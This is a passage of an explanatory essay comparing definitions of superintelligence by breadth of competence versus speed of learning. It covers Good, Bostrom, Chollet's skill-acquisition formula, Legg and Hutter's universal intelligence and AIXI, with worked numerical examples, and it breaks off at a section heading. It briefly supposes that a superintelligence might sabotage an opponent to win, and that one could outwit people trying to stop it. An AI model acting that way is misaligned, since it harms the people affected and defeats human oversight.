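# Defining Intelligence and Superintelligence: Competence at Everything or Speed of Learning

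## What is the disagreement about?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far greater than that of humans. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The best-known definition, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014, also describes superintelligence by what it can do, as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest.

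Psychologists writing about human intelligence have often focused instead on how readily a person learns. Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". In the 1990s, 52 experts signed a statement that counted the ability to "learn quickly and learn from experience" as part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) collected these and many similar definitions in *Universal Intelligence* before proposing their own for machines.

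A performance definition ranks minds by how well they do across tasks, however they came to do so, while a learning definition ranks them by how efficiently they pick up skill at tasks new to them. The rankings often agree, because quick learners tend to end up knowing a lot, but they can differ. A plumber with forty years' experience will fix a boiler that a clever apprentice can't, but the apprentice may learn to lay a roof faster than she would.

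### Doing a task and learning it

A task is a piece of work with some standard for doing it well, and skill is how well a mind does that task at a given moment. Suppose two learners, X and Y, face the same task, scored from 0 to 100%. X starts at 90% and gains 1 point an hour. Y starts at 20% and gains 10 points an hour. After *t* hours, X scores 90 + *t* and Y scores 20 + 10*t*. Their scores are equal when 9*t* = 70, which is after just under eight hours, when both are close to 98%.

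X will seem more able if the two are tested in the morning, but Y will seem more able just after the eighth hour. Y's lead is small and brief, since Y reaches 100% at eight hours and X reaches it at ten. Averaged over those ten hours, X scores 95% and Y only 68%. An employer with one day's work should hire X. An employer whose tasks change every week would probably prefer Y, provided that Y's speed carries over to the next task, which the example doesn't show.

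The starting scores also need explaining. X may have practised for years, done a related job, or have a natural talent. Whatever a learner already has when it first meets a task, whether built in or learned earlier, is usually called its *priors*. Priors also complicate the comparison of speeds. The last ten points of a skill are usually harder to gain than the first ten, so gaining one point an hour at 90% may reflect faster learning than it seems to. A fair comparison of learning speed would give both learners the same priors and a task that neither had seen.

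Legg and Hutter raised the same difficulty by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations but makes mistakes an adult would know to avoid. They called the disagreement "a question of time scale". If only immediate success counts, one mostly measures experience. If success counts however late it comes, a machine that blindly tries a vast number of solutions may count as intelligent. They settled on something in between, the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows.

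It is unclear what counts as learning in an AI model. A model first goes through pretraining, a long period of training on an enormous body of data. Afterwards, a user can show it a few examples of a new task in the text of a request. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that nobody has settled whether picking up a task from such examples counts as learning. It adds that a system with broad enough pretraining could merely simulate learning and still satisfy the learning-based definition. People would then be mistaking competence at many tasks for an ability to learn new ones.

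### The range of tasks and the level reached

A *domain* is a family of tasks that draw on the same body of knowledge or skill, such as chess or plumbing. A *narrow* system is competent in only one or a few domains, however good it is in them. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not play checkers or drive a car.

*General* intelligence is the capacity to learn or solve problems across many domains, and it comes in degrees. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo, which defeated the best human players of the board game Go. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm also broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games. Like Deep Blue, it could not fetch milk, but it was more general.

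None of this settles how *well* a mind does in each domain. For that, Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, offers a ladder of five levels, which apply within one domain at a time:

- subhuman: worse than most people;
- par-human: about as good as most people, better in some places and worse in others;
- weakly superhuman: better than everyone most of the time, and better than most people all of the time;
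- strongly superhuman: better than everyone by a significant margin;
- optimal: so good that improvement is impossible, as with perfect play at noughts and crosses.

A pocket calculator is far better than humans at arithmetic but can do almost nothing else, so a machine's level of performance and its range of tasks need to be measured separately. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes a 2023 scheme by Google DeepMind researchers, "Levels of AGI", that distinguishes depth (performance on specific tasks) from breadth (generality across tasks).

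*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that the "human" in *human-level* sets no definite standard, since there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of time or resources. People also fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. The objection seems right when "human" is used without further detail, and the remedy is to name the comparison group and the task. "Superhuman at chess" could mean better than a typical adult, who may barely know the rules, or better than the world champion, and chess programs were between those two levels for most of their history.

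### A grid of definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term, which some authors use for broad ability, some for human-level ability and some for both. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI on a grid. One axis separates systems that can already *do* tasks from systems that can *learn* to do them. The other axis divides the scope of the tasks into four sizes.

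The widest scope is anything, which in the strictest versions includes every task a computer could in principle perform, even useless ones. The second is anything important, whether or not people can do it. The third is anything humans can do. The AI researcher François Chollet chose something close to this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) because he considers universal intelligence an unsound goal. The fourth is anything important that humans can do. OpenAI uses a version of this in its charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work". The second and third scopes overlap, but neither contains the other, because juggling is a human skill of little importance and some important problems are beyond any unaided person.

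| Scope | Can do it | Can learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as Goldfeder and colleagues read him: adapts to any computable task, given time and resources |
| Anything important | Bostrom: greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest | Goldfeder and colleagues: adapts to exceed humans at any human task, and adapts to useful tasks beyond human reach |
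| Anything humans can do | Hassabis, elsewhere: does pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do | *On the Measure of Intelligence*: acquires skills efficiently over a human-like range of tasks |
| Anything important that humans can do | OpenAI: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Nils Nilsson comes nearest, with machines that people could teach any paid job |

Some of these placements are debatable. Goldfeder and colleagues put Legg and Hutter on the "do" side because Legg and Hutter's formula rewards success. But an agent has to learn in order to succeed in an unfamiliar environment, as Legg and Hutter themselves say. Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, is also hard to place, because his test was whether machines could do the tasks people are paid for, but he wanted to build machines that were educable. Hassabis appears twice because he has used the term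 in two ways. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) doesn't fit either column because it treats learning as one ability to test among others, and divides it into kinds such as learning by observation and learning from reward and punishment.

The grid also leaves out the level of performance. Bostrom asks for a mind that greatly exceeds people, OpenAI for one that outperforms them, and Hassabis, in the "do" column, only for one that can do what they can. Two definitions could share a cell and still differ over whether a machine that only matches people qualifies. Someone also has to decide which tasks are important. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria but leave the choice open.

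Whether current AI systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition it considered, only the performance-based one supported the claim. Definitions based on skill acquisition did not, and the claim could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, and stronger systems have appeared since. But the verdicts differed on the same evidence about the same systems, so more test results of the same kind would not have resolved the disagreement.

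### Why the two kinds of definition grew up apart

Psychologists set out to explain differences between people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain this. A year later Alfred Binet produced the first modern intelligence test, a set of thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, used to compare children who had learning problems with others of the same age. What a person already knows can be a misleading measure for such comparisons. Legg and Hutter note that someone with a great capacity to learn may know little because they lacked schooling, and that it would be a mistake to call them unintelligent. This is presumably why many definitions refer to capacity.

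Psychologists have often defined intelligence by the ability to learn, but most standard intelligence tests don't test that ability directly. These tests, which Legg and Hutter call static, measure what a person knows and how well they solve one-off problems, and leave the tester to infer how well they learn. In a dynamic test, the tester acts as a teacher, gives feedback after each attempt and watches how the person adapts. Dynamic tests cost more and are more open to bias from the tester, and they had not become well established when Legg and Hutter wrote.

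Writers on superintelligence cared about its consequences. Good used his definition to argue that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". As long as the first such machine has the skills, how quickly it acquired them makes little difference to the argument, and differences between people matter even less. LessWrong's *general intelligence*, an article on a forum about reasoning and AI, makes a comparison with building the first aeroplane, which requires knowing how birds stay up at all, not a score that predicts which pigeon flies fastest. By the same reasoning, the important question is what separates humans from chimpanzees.

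Krakauer observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to psychology, where the term already referred to correlations between abilities. But the two fields were never completely separate. Legg and Hutter distilled their definition from ten given by psychologists, most of which mention learning or adaptation. The LessWrong article, which comes from a community very concerned with superintelligence, describes general intelligence as the capacity that lets humans learn a huge variety of domains for which they have no instincts.

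### Three questions to keep apart

Facts about minds can inform a definition of intelligence, but they can't settle it alone. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who judged a precise replacement for a loose everyday word by how well it served a scientific purpose, not as strictly right or wrong. Carnap found that people arguing over the word "probability" had two different ideas in mind, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may also refer to different ideas that no broader concept covers. Chen hopes it doesn't, and proposes a single definition based on the ability to predict and to benefit from prediction.

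Whether "general" means "superhuman" is a separate question, since "general" describes the range of tasks a system can do and "superhuman" describes its level of skill. A machine could have either without the other, but the two are easy to confuse because humans are the only clear example of a highly general mind, and human breadth has always come with human skill.

A third question is whether human intelligence is general at all. Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans are not general "in any meaningful way", and co-author Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, publicly disputed the point with Hassabis in December 2025. Part of the disagreement comes from what human abilities are compared with, since they cover a tiny fraction of all computable tasks but a far wider range than a chimpanzee's. A view on this question doesn't commit anyone to a view on the other two. For example, someone could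 define intelligence as speed of learning, think that people learn quickly only within a modest range, and still expect machines to outdo them at everything within that range.

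## What does it mean to define superintelligence by how much it can do?

A performance definition of superintelligence has to specify which humans the machine must beat, at which tasks, and by how much. Authors since 1965 have given different answers, and a machine could easily meet one definition while falling far short of another.

### From one clever person to a whole research field

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) requires an "ultraintelligent machine" to far surpass "any man however clever", so the comparison is with individuals. The machine would have to beat the best chess player at chess and the best chemist at chemistry, but not a whole chemistry department.

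This matters for Good's argument that such a machine could design better machines, because people mostly design machines in teams. No engineer could design a modern computer chip alone, and a machine far better than any one engineer might not be able to either. It could probably design one by running many copies of itself, but the copies would have to work well together, which Good's definition doesn't guarantee.

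Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared machines with the best human brains. His better-known 2014 definition refers only to "humans", without specifying whether they are typical or the best, or whether they work alone or together. It covers "virtually all" domains of interest, which allows for exceptions. Any such definition needs some, because nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, for example. Yudkowsky allows for this by requiring a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Under the rules of noughts and crosses, it could only draw against a competent player, though in a real game it might sabotage its opponent to win.

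Bostrom's 2014 book also describes three forms that superintelligence could take, each of which has a short entry on the EA Forum. According to *Speed superintelligence*, the first form can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Collective superintelligence* describes a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Current systems presumably include companies and scientific communities, so this is a higher bar than outperforming a typical human mind. *Quality superintelligence* describes a mind that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Such a mind could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

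*Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, compares speed, collective and quality superintelligence to bakers who bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. Speed and numbers aren't interchangeable. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would finish only a little sooner than one. Grace suggests that a fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could, since a collective has to divide up the work and spend effort on communication. She adds that one fast system could try varied approaches in turn, though a group has the advantage of combining people with different knowledge.

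It is less clear that speed alone would satisfy Bostrom's general definition. Suppose an average person could think a thousand times faster. They would win almost any contest with a deadline, and could fit a thousand years of thought into one year. But if some problems are ones an average person would never solve, however long they had, the extra speed wouldn't solve them directly. Bostrom answers that the three forms of superintelligence have different "direct reach" but the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. The fast thinker, for example, could use the extra time to build a better mind.

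Thinking faster is also different from learning from less experience. Someone whose brain ran a thousand times faster might still need to hear just as many sentences to learn Finnish. Learning it from conversation might then take just as long, because Finns would still talk at their usual speed.

### The 2025 Statement and DeepMind's definition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The petition has gathered more than 71,000 signatures since its launch on 22 October 2025, which Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The call doesn't define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans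 on essentially all cognitive tasks".

The institute has also used a looser version. In a press release for the campaign, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, Hardin (2026) defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". On a list of 100 tasks, a machine that beat everyone at 51 would meet this version but fall far short of "essentially all". Neither version makes clear whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together. That ambiguity is acceptable in a petition but probably wouldn't be in a law, because a company would need to know which systems it was not allowed to build.

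In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a much higher bar for superintelligence. They use AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, though they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks because current models are already superhuman in many respects. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold don't qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

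To make this concrete, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. An ASI would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. With 30,000 experts, that means outdoing 300,000 years of expert work in at most one year. The group is about the size of a large corporation or an entire specialised research field. If its best member would do better alone than the group, the ASI must beat that member's result instead. The ASI may itself be a collective of millions of copies. They chose such a high bar partly to avoid separating individuals from collectives. They accept that a system at expert level in everything, but no higher, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI.

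| Source | Humans to beat | Tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any one person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, not further specified | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly |
| Yudkowsky | All humans | All cognitive domains | Significant, unless performance is already optimal |
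| Future of Life Institute | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant |
| Hardin | All humans | Most cognitive tasks | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, with ten years and 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Reliably better, at least ten times faster |

A machine that already had every relevant skill could meet any of these definitions without learning another. But research involves finding things out and then using them, so it's hard to see how a machine could do ten years' worth of it without learning. A definition that covers a wide enough range of tasks therefore implicitly requires learning.

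The contest that Genewein and colleagues describe is also hypothetical, since nobody will isolate 30,000 experts for a decade with computers from 2010. Yudkowsky offers a test that doesn't need a contest. If a machine is superintelligent, no person or group should be able to predict which way it will err. Its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun may be wrong, but nobody should be able to predict that the estimate will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since the machine would already have accounted for that. One clear case of someone predicting the direction of an error would be strong evidence that a machine wasn't superintelligent, though failing to find such a case wouldn't prove that it was.

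### Does the human standard keep moving?

People can do more with better tools, so any definition that compares machines with people may have a threshold that rises as tools improve. Genewein and colleagues raise this objection to their own definitions and illustrate it with an extreme case. People could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and having it do the task. If that counted as human performance, nothing could ever be superintelligent.

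Less extreme cases have already arisen. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements of AI, including the translation of Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If the AI counts as a tool, people became much better at this sort of work in 2026, and machines now have a higher standard to beat. If it counts as a competitor, it did something that no unaided programmer could have done in the time.

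Genewein and colleagues solve the problem by limiting the humans to the tools of 2010, so later inventions can't raise the standard. They presumably chose that year because it was before modern machine learning took off. The date is somewhat arbitrary, but 2009 or 2011 would give nearly the same standard. It's still unclear how to treat a task that depends on knowledge from after 2010. The same fix would work for Good's definition or Bostrom's. The objection therefore shows that a definition of this kind must specify which tools the humans have, not that comparing machines with humans is a mistake.

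They also consider a definition that doesn't depend on a date, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would count as ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. This could be a much higher bar, because people might keep adding something useful to very capable systems for a long time. They decided against it partly because the name is easy to misunderstand. Even if people could contribute no further thinking, the system would still need them to produce things that people find useful.

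A moving standard is right for some purposes. For example, whether a machine could outwit people trying to stop it depends on the tools those people have at the time, including their own AI.

### A measure with no humans in it

Legg and Hutter faced a similar problem with IQ. An IQ score describes how someone performs relative to other people, and it works because the human population changes slowly. A population of machines would change with every new model, and some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others. Legg and Hutter therefore wanted an absolute scale, so that a machine's score wouldn't depend on which others had been tested.

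They start from the idea that an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach its goals across many different environments. The agent can be anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

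The next step is to score an agent in a single environment, which requires deciding how much early success should count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every round with one that earns about 0.2 a round while it experiments for 80 rounds, and 1.0 a round after that. After 100 rounds their totals are 90 and 36, and the second agent doesn't catch up until about round 640. To avoid choosing a cut-off round, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The environment then determines how much reward is available early and how much later. An agent's score there, *V*, is its expected total reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

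Legg and Hutter then combine the scores from every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. This follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

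To measure simplicity they use *Kolmogorov complexity*, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity because there is usually no way to describe it that is much shorter than the string itself. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so the weight is 2^(−*K*). The full measure, which they call universal intelligence and write as the Greek letter upsilon, is:

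Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments that meet the limit on total reward.

An environment can be complex and still be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine a complex world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It gets a low weight because the weights depend on the length of the environment's description, not on how hard it is to do well there.

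The measure strongly favours breadth. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score lower than a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Deep Blue is far better at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and the basic program can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a person would score. They thought a person might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. No one can calculate an exact score either, since no program can compute *K* in general. So the measure ranks minds but doesn't set a threshold for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use it only as an informal guide. They place ASI well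 above AGI on the scale and leave the exact thresholds open.

### How the weights can change the ranking

To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A is perfect in the simplest, poor in the next and useless in the last, while Agent B is fairly good in all three.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
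| First | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |

A's total is 0.25 + 0.025 + 0 = 0.275. B's is 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.244, so A is more intelligent by this measure. If each environment instead had a complexity of 3 bits, all three weights would be 1/8. A's total would fall to 1.2/8 = 0.15 and B's to 1.8/8 = 0.225, putting B ahead even though neither agent had changed.

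The weights can change in this way because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a few bits, while another might need thousands. Legg and Hutter measure length on a *reference machine*, which is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). There are infinitely many to choose from.

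Any universal machine can run another's programs with the help of an interpreter, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the interpreter. This fixed increase hardly matters for many purposes, such as compressing a very long file. But in the formula for Υ, the length of the shortest program, *K*, is in the exponent, so if the interpreter is 100 bits long, switching machines could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

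*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of weights can change an agent's score. If the agent with the highest possible score on some reference machine moves "left" first, we can design an environment that gives no reward forever after that move, and the maximum reward forever after any other first move. We can then give this environment 99.9% of the total weight and spread the other 0.1% over all the environments in the same proportions as before. These weights are still legitimate, because every computable environment has some weight. But the original agent now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999.

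Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score as close as you like to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", although Hutter had helped invent it and the 2007 paper had listed objectivity among its merits.

One reply is that these weights are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already admitted that the ranking of agents could depend on the reference machine, and suggested allowing only very simple machines. They expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for picking out the natural ones. Requiring a short interpreter on some standard machine still leaves someone to choose the standard machine. Markus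 Müller looked for a stable set of probabilities based on how easily the machines can simulate one another, and found that no such set exists.

A practical test can avoid some of the trouble by using only questions with one clearly simplest answer. The C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, does this with puzzles such as continuing the sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Legg and Hutter note that this makes the test less sensitive to the choice of machine. But the C-Test only requires the agent to spot patterns, not to act in an environment that responds to it.

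We can also accept that the weights are a choice. Genewein and colleagues mention the criticism that average success over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours. Choosing a different reference machine is one way to give more weight to worlds that matter to us. That seems reasonable, but we would have to decide which tasks matter, as we do when applying Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest".

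I think the objection refutes the claim that there is one correct ranking of all minds, but a ranking can still be useful if whoever makes it states the weights. Leike and Hutter prove that for any two agents that behave differently, there is some computable environment in which the first does better and another in which the second does. Which agent ranks higher therefore depends on how the environments are weighted.

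### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent with the highest possible Υ is called AIXI, and Hutter described it before he and Legg proposed the measure. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each one the weight 2^(−*K*). After each action, it lowers the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the result badly. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible plan across the remaining hypotheses and takes the first step of the best one.

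AIXI's top score is unsurprising, since Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier one that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations. No computer can run AIXI, because it relies on *K*. Programs that approximate it are too slow to be practical.

AIXI has the highest average performance across all environments, but an agent that starts with more relevant knowledge can beat it in a particular one. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would do much better, because its designers built in a good deal of knowledge about roads, while AIXI would have to learn what a road is.

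### Why a performance measure ends up rewarding learning

AIXI is a learner because its score depends on success in environments it can't identify beforehand. Suppose there are two equally simple environments, each lasting ten rounds. Each round, one gives a reward of 0.1 for pressing the left button, and the other gives the same reward for pressing the right button. An agent that always presses left scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second, an average of 0.5. An agent that starts with left and switches after one failure scores 1 and 0.9, an average of 0.95. One that switches only after three failures averages 0.85. All three agents are equally good at pressing buttons, so their scores differ only because of whether they learn and how quickly.

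Legg and Hutter also say that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from past data, not how much computing the agent needs. They argue that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

A trained language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, while AIXI starts with none of it. Genewein and colleagues therefore conclude that the fair comparison is between AIXI and the model's design together with its training method, scored over the whole period of learning. A comparison with the trained model would be fair only if AIXI were first given the same training data.

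At this theoretical limit, the performance definition and the learning definition describe the same mind. AIXI has the highest average reward over all computable environments. Its prediction method, Solomonoff induction, also makes the fewest mistakes on average over those environments, so no other method learns to predict from less data. Both results depend on how the environments are weighted.

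Bad weights can even stop AIXI from learning. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" set of weights that makes AIXI almost certain it will never get reward again if it departs from some fixed routine. As long as the routine gives reasonably high reward, AIXI never departs from it, and so never discovers that this belief is false. If the routine predicts bits correctly only a third of the time, AIXI will do worse than random guessing. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) confirms that AIXI can have no general guarantee against a bad choice of reference machine, although such a guarantee exists for prediction.

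As a remedy, Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that explores more. With any reference machine, the gap between BayesExp's performance and the best possible performance, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. But BayesExp has to try actions even when there is good reason to expect them to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

The two definitions can also give different answers for machines that could actually exist. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could score almost as well as AIXI by looking up AIXI's moves in an enormous table, as long as the table covered enough of the early steps. Because the table would list a response to every possible sequence of events, the agent would seem to adapt although nothing inside it had changed. Legg and Hutter say they would still count a machine as intelligent if it succeeded in a huge range of environments, however it did so.

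Nobody could build such a table for every environment, but preparing a machine for a short list of known tasks is much easier. Genewein and colleagues say that a more specialised system may well beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but that AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the set becomes broader. A high score on a narrow range of tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a machine learns. On a very wide range, a machine that can't learn will run out of prepared answers and start to fail.

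## What does it mean to define intelligence by how fast something learns?

Chollet's definition is the best-known attempt to measure learning ability itself. He set it out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* because he thought high scores were misleading AI researchers. He argued that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. With enough recorded play, even a lookup table could master any video game by copying the move stored for the most similar situation.

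OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days reliable ways to beat it.

A person who plays chess at a high level is almost certainly intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the abilities needed to learn it are useful for many other tasks. The same skill in a machine doesn't support that conclusion, because an engineer may have worked out how to play well and written the method into a program. In that case the intelligence was the engineer's, and Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper that record a proof.

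### What the formula counts

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the learner knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far the test differs from its training. An efficient learner gains a lot of skill from a little information. The formula does not include learning time, so a learner that studies one example for a year can outscore one that processes a thousand examples in a second.

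In each round of training, the task presents a situation and the learner writes a program to respond to it. The task then scores the response and returns feedback, which the learner uses to revise itself. When training ends, the learner hands over a final program, which faces new situations without the learner's help. The program's average score in those situations is its *skill*. Skill is therefore a property of the program, while intelligence is a property of the learner that wrote it. With a game-playing neural network, the learner is the training algorithm and the program is the trained network.

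Chollet measures the other quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. He takes the shortest program that does the task well enough (the *solution*) and asks where the information in it comes from.

*Priors* are the share of the solution that the learner already has when training starts. If the solution is 1,000 bits long, and someone who could inspect the untrained learner would need only 300 more bits to write it down, the priors are 0.7. Irrelevant knowledge barely counts, so knowing botany adds almost nothing to a chess learner's priors.

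*Experience* is the relevant information that the learner receives in training, again as a share of the solution. Information counts only while it is new to the learner. If a fast learner gets all it needs from the first ten rounds of a hundred-round course, Chollet counts only those ten, but he counts all hundred for a slow learner that needs them.

*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing given the untrained learner and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. If that program also works in new situations, the difficulty is zero. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner is shown that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that numbers above zero are true, but this rule fails on the next number, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program would get it right by keeping the information the simple rule discards: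 it stores both numbers and copies the label of the nearer one.

For one task, and one course of training that succeeds, the score is:

value × skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The skill here is a pass mark, such as 80%, and the value is how much the tester cares about reaching it at this task. Training can go differently from one attempt to the next, so Chollet multiplies each successful course by its probability and adds up the results. A learner that reaches the pass mark only half the time gets about half the credit. He then averages over every task in the range. With slightly simplified symbols, the whole formula is:

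I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here ω is the value of the task, θ is the pass mark, p(C) is the probability of a course of training C, GD is the generalisation difficulty, P is the priors and E is the experience. The sum covers only the courses that get the learner to the pass mark. A second version of the formula replaces the pass mark with the highest skill the learner could reach.

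*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates Chollet's formula as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure a learner needs. This version is easier to remember, but Chollet's formula does not include speed.

### Two systems learn the same game

Suppose two systems, Novice and Veteran, learn a new video game with a pass mark of 80%. Novice starts with little knowledge and passes after ten rounds. Veteran passes after two, but it has already trained on 10,000 similar games. If we count only rounds of the new game, Veteran learns five times as fast.

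Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long. Novice starts with 100 of them and gets the other 900 from its ten rounds. Veteran starts with 900 and gets the other 100 from its two rounds.

| | Novice | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to reach 80% | 10 | 2 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Experience | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Priors + experience | 1 | 1 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Score, if the task's value is 1 | 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.05 ÷ 1 = 0.04 |

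Veteran looks nine times as efficient as Novice if we count only experience. Counting priors too makes them equally efficient, because each system used the same total amount of information. Including the difficulty term then makes Novice ten times as efficient as Veteran.

The two difficulty figures are invented, but Veteran's couldn't be much higher than 0.1, because it starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits and can be missing at most 100. The formula therefore penalises priors in two ways, by adding them to the denominator and limiting the numerator.

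The ranking also depends on what Veteran learned from the 10,000 games. If those games had little in common with the new one, Veteran's priors would be small, and passing after two rounds would be remarkable. We can't tell from the number of earlier games how similar they were to the new one.

### A very able beginner

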